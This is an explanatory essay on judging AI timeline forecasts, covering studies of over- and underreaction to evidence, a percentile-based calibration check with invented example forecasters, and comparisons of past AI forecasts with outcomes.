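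Whether people overreact to evidence depends on how strong it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people clues about which of two equally likely possibilities was true, and told them how reliable each clue was, using 16 levels of reliability. When a clue should have moved a belief from 50% to less than about 64%, people tended to revise too far, and they treated very weak clues as if they were twice as strong. When a clue was stronger than that, they didn't revise far enough.

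The same economists found a similar pattern in more than five million sports bets and four million stock-market option prices. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news revealed little about it, and too little when the outcome was close. Most AI news is weak evidence about an arrival date several years away, so AI forecasters probably tend to overreact to ordinary releases. The pattern also suggests they may underreact to unusually strong evidence.

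### Small revisions and repeated answers

Psychologists have also compared forecasters' habits with their accuracy. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) used data from the Good Judgment Project, which won a four-year forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They studied 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions, which typically lasted about three months. The average participant made one forecast per question and revised it once, and a typical revision was 20 percentage points.

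The researchers randomly divided each person's questions into two sets, measured the person's habits on one and checked their accuracy on the other. This prevented luck on a particular question from affecting both measurements. They then grouped people by how often and how far they revised their forecasts. The table shows the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Frequent revisions | Infrequent revisions |
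|---|---|---|
| Small revisions | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Large revisions | 0.37 | 0.43 |

People who made small, frequent revisions were clearly the most accurate, for two reasons. Those who made small revisions had better first forecasts and so had less to correct. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else but improved more over time. They also logged in more often and read more of the news on the tournament's website.

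Copying the small steps would not have helped the others. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts with every revision 30% smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making revisions 20–30% larger improved it by only 0.3%. An hour of training led people to make smaller revisions and more accurate forecasts, but it gave no general advice to take small steps. It taught them to use past frequencies and combine sources.

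The recalculation suggests that people reacted slightly too little, yet the same study found too much movement when it applied Augenblick and Rabin's test. These results are compatible because the recalculation scored only the last forecast on each question, whereas the test covers the whole path. Forecasters may have overreacted to weak evidence early on and then underreacted to strong evidence later, as the betting markets did. People who made small revisions showed almost the right amount of movement on the test, and those who made large ones accounted for most of the excess.

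Atanasov and colleagues also counted how often people re-entered their previous probability. About 19% of forecasts were repeats, and people who repeated forecasts more often were slightly less accurate. Other things being equal, the researchers' estimates imply a score of 0.35 for someone who repeats 1% of their forecasts and 0.37 for someone who repeats 37% (lower is better). The difference was no longer statistically clear after they allowed for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

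This is the most direct evidence on whether an unchanged forecast is a bad sign, and it suggests a small effect at most. Deadlines may explain part of that effect, since timing mattered for 92% of the questions. Someone who keeps repeating "25%" as a deadline approaches has usually forgotten to account for the time that has passed. Someone forecasting AI who gives the same chance of arrival by 2030 year after year may be making this mistake.

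The researchers warned that their results might not apply when large changes are more common, as in drug trials, where a few announcements contain most of the information. AI timelines may be closer to that case than world politics is, especially if reports such as METR's matter more than months of ordinary news.

### What one forecaster's record cannot show

A single AI timeline provides too little data for these tests. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin proved that a coherent forecaster has less than a 5% chance of accumulating more than 2.07 of movement, and their calculations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31. Even someone whose forecast swung by 20 points every month would take nearly three years to reach 1.31.

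Too little movement is even harder to detect. In Lawrence's example, half of all coherent forecasters would drift gradually from 50% to zero with almost no measured movement, so nobody can prove from one question that a forecaster moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when the total movement is at least 3, which takes about a dozen resolved questions that started at 50%.

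A list of dates is less informative than a list of probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin showed that any series of mean dates, however erratic, could come from a coherent forecaster who always saw a tiny chance of a huge change. Readers also need to know the spread of each forecast, because the law of total variance implies that a coherent forecaster's squared movement in the mean must on average equal the fall in the variance.

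The squared changes between Lifland's successive dates of 2032, 2031, 2033 and 2035 add up to only nine, even though the dates look unsettled. They were medians, so the rule doesn't strictly apply to them. If they had been means and his initial standard deviation had been ten years, a narrowing to 9.5 years would have been enough to justify these changes.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything. A forecaster who ignores all the evidence and says 50% until the answer is known makes one jump of 50 points, and 0.5² is exactly the expected 0.25. Someone who reasons consistently from a false picture of the world can also pass if the test uses only their beliefs and not the final outcomes. The test detects a tendency to drift back towards 50% or away from it, so it can't show whether an unchanged forecast reflects careful thought or inattention.

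Errors in the record can instead make a good forecaster seem to overreact. If each recorded probability differs from the real belief by a random error with variance σ², every recorded change contains two errors, which add 2σ² to the movement on average. If rounding and carelessness produce a typical error of three percentage points, 208 weekly forecasts would add about 0.37 of false movement, more than the 0.25 the forecaster should accumulate in total. Sixteen quarterly forecasts would add only 0.03.

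Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, encountered this problem when studying how five AI models chose chemistry and biology experiments. They estimated the models' beliefs by having another AI model read their written reasoning, which was bound to introduce errors. To see how much these errors mattered, they simulated a perfectly rational agent, added similar errors to its recorded beliefs, and found that the standard test wrongly showed it overreacting.

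They corrected for this by using a pattern that random errors create. If one record is too high by chance, the change leading up to it will be too large and the next change will tend to go the other way. The strength of this zigzag shows how much movement to subtract. After the correction, the simulated agent passed the test, but the five AI models still overreacted to new data.

The correction assumes that the error in one record is unrelated to the error in the next. That may be reasonable for rounding, but a forecaster's gloomy mood about AI can last for months. It is also debatable whether such a mood counts as an error in the record. If it changes only the number the forecaster writes down, their reasoning may be sound, but if it changes what they believe, the extra movement in their forecasts is a real fault.

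## Checking whether a timeline is overconfident

Eli Lifland listed six things people might mean when they call a timeline overconfident, including a probability too far from 50%, an arrogant tone, an unwillingness to change one's mind, and a distribution that looks wrong to the critic in some unstated way. Every distribution gives a very low probability to some range of dates, so a critic can always call some part of it overconfident.

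Three complaints matter most for timelines, and each calls for a different correction.

| Complaint | What goes wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Outcomes often fall outside the forecaster's ranges, on both sides | Widen the distribution |
| Too early or too late | Outcomes keep falling on the same side of the median | Move the distribution |
| Too slow to change | The forecaster sees informative evidence but hardly revises | Give new evidence more weight |

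An unchanged median doesn't prove that a forecaster is overconfident, wrong about the date, or too slow to change. Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 2032 two years in a row. Their 80% interval could run from 2031 to 2034 or from 2028 to 2070, so the median doesn't show how confident they are. It also doesn't show whether 2032 is too early or too late, which depends on when AI arrives. And the forecaster was too slow to change only if the year's evidence favoured some dates over others, which Ana's on-trend models did not.

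### The percentile check

AI will reach any given milestone only once, so nobody can count how often a forecaster's timelines turn out right. But the same person can forecast many things that happen sooner, such as test scores and company revenues, and these forecasts show whether their ranges tend to be too narrow. The check has four steps:

1. Before the period starts, choose several measurable indicators that bear on the timeline, and fix the source and date for each result.
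2. Write down percentiles for each one, for example the 5th, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th.
3. When the period ends, record the percentile at which each outcome fell.
4. Look for too many outcomes in the tails, or too many on one side of the median.

If the forecasts are well calibrated, an outcome is as likely to fall between the 90th and 100th percentiles of its forecast as between the 40th and 50th. Over many forecasts, the recorded percentiles should therefore be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Statisticians call each recorded percentile a probability integral transform and plot them all as a histogram. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, a U shape means the forecasts were too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they were too wide. Bias makes the histogram lopsided.

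Even forecasts that are only modestly too narrow produce a U-shaped histogram. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows one for forecasts with three-quarters of the correct spread. If such a forecast is a bell curve, its 80% interval contains the outcome only 66% of the time.

Two invented forecasters, Gita and Hugo, write down percentiles for ten indicators at the start of 2027. Gita's 90th percentile for the maths test is a score of 86%, and her 95th is 89%. The best model scores 90%, so she records the outcome at about the 96th percentile. In the table, a higher percentile always means AI advanced or spread faster relative to the forecaster's expectations.

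| Indicator | Gita | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Maths test | 96 | 4 |
| Coding test | 93 | 95 |
| Computer-use test | 84 | 58 |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 97 | 92 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 91 | 97 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | 71 | 7 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 55 | 41 |
| Computing power used for the largest model | 62 | 8 |
| Share of one company's research led by AI | 76 | 66 |
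| Share of large firms using AI agents | 38 | 35 |
| **Outside the 80% interval** | 4 | 6 |
| **Above the median** | 9 | 5 |

A calibrated forecaster expects two of the ten outcomes to fall outside the 80% interval. Six or more would fall outside it less than 1% of the time if the indicators were independent, so Hugo's ranges are probably too narrow. His misses are split evenly between high and low, so he has no reason to expect faster progress in general.

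Gita's four misses are much weaker evidence that her ranges are too narrow, because a calibrated forecaster would have four or more misses about 12% of the time. But nine of her ten outcomes were above her median, which would happen by chance only 1% of the time. She should consider shifting her forecasts towards faster progress before she widens them.

### Why ten indicators may count as two

We get that 1% only by treating each indicator as a separate test of Gita's judgement. But a better model usually scores higher on maths, coding and computer use, so one unexpected advance can push several outcomes above her median. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes such a correlation among the five tests in a forecasting survey, perhaps because they all measure the same underlying ability.

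A formula from survey research gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n indicators have an average correlation of r with each other, their average is only as informative as that of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With ten indicators and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10 / 5.5, or 1.8. Correlation affects Gita's result just as much. If the forecast errors follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, every count of outcomes above the median, from zero to ten, is equally likely. The chance of nine or more is then 2/11, or 18%, instead of 1%.

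A shared surprise explains Hugo's results less well, since it would tend to push his outcomes in the same direction. Both would learn more by choosing less related indicators and repeating the check for several years. If 20 of 50 independent outcomes fell outside a forecaster's 80% intervals, chance would be a very poor explanation, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about one time in a thousand.

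*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that evenly spread percentiles don't guarantee that forecasts are calibrated in every way that matters. Someone might consistently expect too little progress on tests and too much on real work. The high percentiles from the tests and the low ones from the work would combine into a flat histogram, so it helps to check each kind of indicator separately. Naam argues that AI forecasters do expect too much progress on real work.

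### What one outcome rated at 4% can show

In August 2026, the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model at the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's November report implied.

If a calibrated forecaster follows ten independent indicators, there is a 34% chance that at least one will land in the top 4% of its forecast distribution, and people will talk about that one most. A single such result is stronger evidence of overconfidence if the forecaster said in advance that this indicator was the most important.

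A miss like this is still evidence that something was wrong with the forecast. A sound model would produce one 4% of the time. If a reader thought there was a 20% chance that the model was badly flawed, and that a flawed model would miss like this 15% of the time, the miss would raise their probability of a serious flaw to 48%.

This one miss isn't enough to tell whether the forecast of the speed-up was too low or too narrow, and it is even weaker evidence about whether the forecasters were slow to change their minds. If the forecast had been a bell curve, moving its centre up by three-quarters of a standard deviation would have raised the chance of this outcome from 4% to 16%. Keeping the centre where it was and making the curve about 1.75 times as wide would have had the same effect.

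The percentile is also uncertain because METR estimated the speed-up from evidence that outsiders mostly can't see. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", Mother Jones reported.

### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

We can sometimes tell that a group's ranges are too narrow before we know the outcomes. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% intervals on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of the other participants AI would beat in a programming contest. Although anyone could have answered "between 0% and 100%", the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could fall within more than half of them. This shows that the group was overconfident, but it doesn't show which members were.

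The record on bias is mixed. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that their predictions, taken together, had neither underestimated nor exaggerated progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed 38 resolved questions from a later tournament and found that participants had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it most.

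The AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter, ran the survey that Epoch AI analysed. Half of its 421 participants expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. They predicted the following for the end of 2025:

| Indicator | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
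| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast, but five or more would be above it 23% of the time by chance even if the indicators were independent. The revenue forecast was badly wrong, though part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. Medians alone can't show whether the participants' ranges were too narrow.

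Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. A good result on the percentile check therefore supports a timeline only to the extent that the indicators are good guides to when human-level AI will arrive.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of progress

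By late 2026 the errors were much more one-sided. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

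| Indicator | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
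| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040.

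In March 2025, Todd also published figures for where a "continuation of trend" would lead by the end of 2026. He now judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. Of the five formal forecasts he made later that year, three outcomes were inside his intervals or heading that way, and two were far above them. Two misses out of five would be unremarkable for 80% intervals, since a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two 26% of the time. With 90% intervals, that would happen 8% of the time.

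His explanation makes the direction of the errors less damning than it looks. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, so most outcomes would fall on the same side of his medians whichever trend continued. But his ranges should have covered both trends, and for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro they didn't. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

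The ranking of the groups calls for some caution, because the most optimistic forecasters will look best in a period of unexpectedly fast progress. The ranking also depends on the choice of indicators. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far, and his forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

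### The expert panel's median of 2050

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in the survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

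The definition is demanding. A commercially available AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Under that condition, the chance of arrival is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the panel's unconditional median is closer to 2057. This is approximate because the figures are medians of many people's answers.

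The panel's nearer forecasts look too slow. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, 2.4 doublings short of eight. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would get there in about 17 months, in autumn 2027. The experts also expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

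This is a good reason to doubt the panel's views on software tests, but a weaker reason to reject the 2050 date. Under the panel's definition, an expert could reasonably think that success on tests will take decades to spread to every office job. The survey also took place six months before METR reported on Anthropic.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a little evidence on how readily its panelists change their minds. It asked them twice, about nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small for a period in which AI repeatedly beat expectations, but they don't prove that anyone updated too slowly, because test performance is not the same as importance to society.

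### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He uses "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

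Ord's main argument starts from disagreement. Many intelligent, well-informed people have studied the question and reached very different answers, drawing on knowledge from different fields that no one person can fully judge. To hold a narrow timeline, you have to think it very unlikely that the people who disagree with you see things more clearly than you do, but Ord says that among equals this happens half the time.

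He adds that the experts' distributions are broad and overlap a great deal, even when their medians are far apart. He suggests averaging the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, who expects AI much later, as a reasonable starting point. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If the same were true of a timeline, the averaged distribution would have twice the variance of a typical expert's, and a standard deviation 1.4 times as large.

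A broad distribution can become an excuse for ignoring evidence. When experts disagree, it matters whose predictions have come true. Suppose three experts give chances of 60%, 30% and 10% to arrival by 2030. Their equally weighted average is 33%. If the past year's events were four times as likely on the first expert's view as on the third's, and twice as likely on the second's as on the third's, the weights should be 4, 2 and 1, which raises the average to 44%. The new distribution is still broad, but a person who stayed at 33% because "experts disagree" would be too slow to change.

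Distributions can also be too broad. A forecaster who says that next year's time horizon will be between one hour and one million hours will almost certainly be right, but the range is too wide to plan around. Over many such forecasts, the percentile check would show a hump because outcomes would bunch in the middle of the ranges. Ord doesn't recommend forecasts this vague, and his distribution still gives about a 20% chance of arrival within five years.

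### Widening the output of a model

Forecasters who use a computer model have another reason to widen their forecasts, since the model may be wrong in ways its distribution doesn't account for. In August 2026, Halstead thought his group's model was too confident about when the Automated Coder would arrive, so he lowered the model's 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

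One way to understand the adjustment is as an average of two forecasts. Halstead's figures are what you would get by giving the model a 75% weight and the other 25% to a more cautious forecast, with a 30% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035:

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

Halstead didn't say he used these weights, but working them out is a useful test of any such adjustment. A forecaster who can't believe the second forecast should adjust by a different amount.

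Both of Halstead's changes shifted the forecast later as well as widening it. His reasons included unknown problems and the possibility that unreliable reasoning or misaligned goals would limit how useful AI was for coding. He also listed reasons to expect faster progress, such as higher spending on AI than the model assumed. METR's report then pointed to a speed-up that was very unlikely under the model, and the extra probability after 2035 did not account for it. A forecaster who worries that a model is too narrow should consider what it might have missed in both directions.

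### Giving early arrival more weight in a plan

Some people accept a broad distribution of arrival dates but still think most work on AI safety should assume an early arrival. If AI arrives soon, the world will look much as it does now, so work suited to those conditions is easier to design. Fewer people will have had time to prepare, and the danger may be greater, so each person's contribution could matter more.

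Ord gives a 20% chance of AI arriving within five years. Suppose an hour of work is worth four times as much if it does. Early arrival then accounts for 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units of expected value and later arrival for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so half the value of the work comes from a case with a 20% chance. This is a reason to spend more effort on that case, but not to raise its probability. People who announce a short timeline because it is the most useful one to plan for will rightly look overconfident on the percentile check.

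Ord agrees that governments and universities should do more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may have focused on it too much. Long projects can be worth the risk of finishing too late. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, so on his timeline it has a one-in-five chance of being too late and keeps 80% of its value. Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects AI much sooner than Ord does, rejects any plan that works only if AI arrives after 2027. He also rejects any plan that depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.
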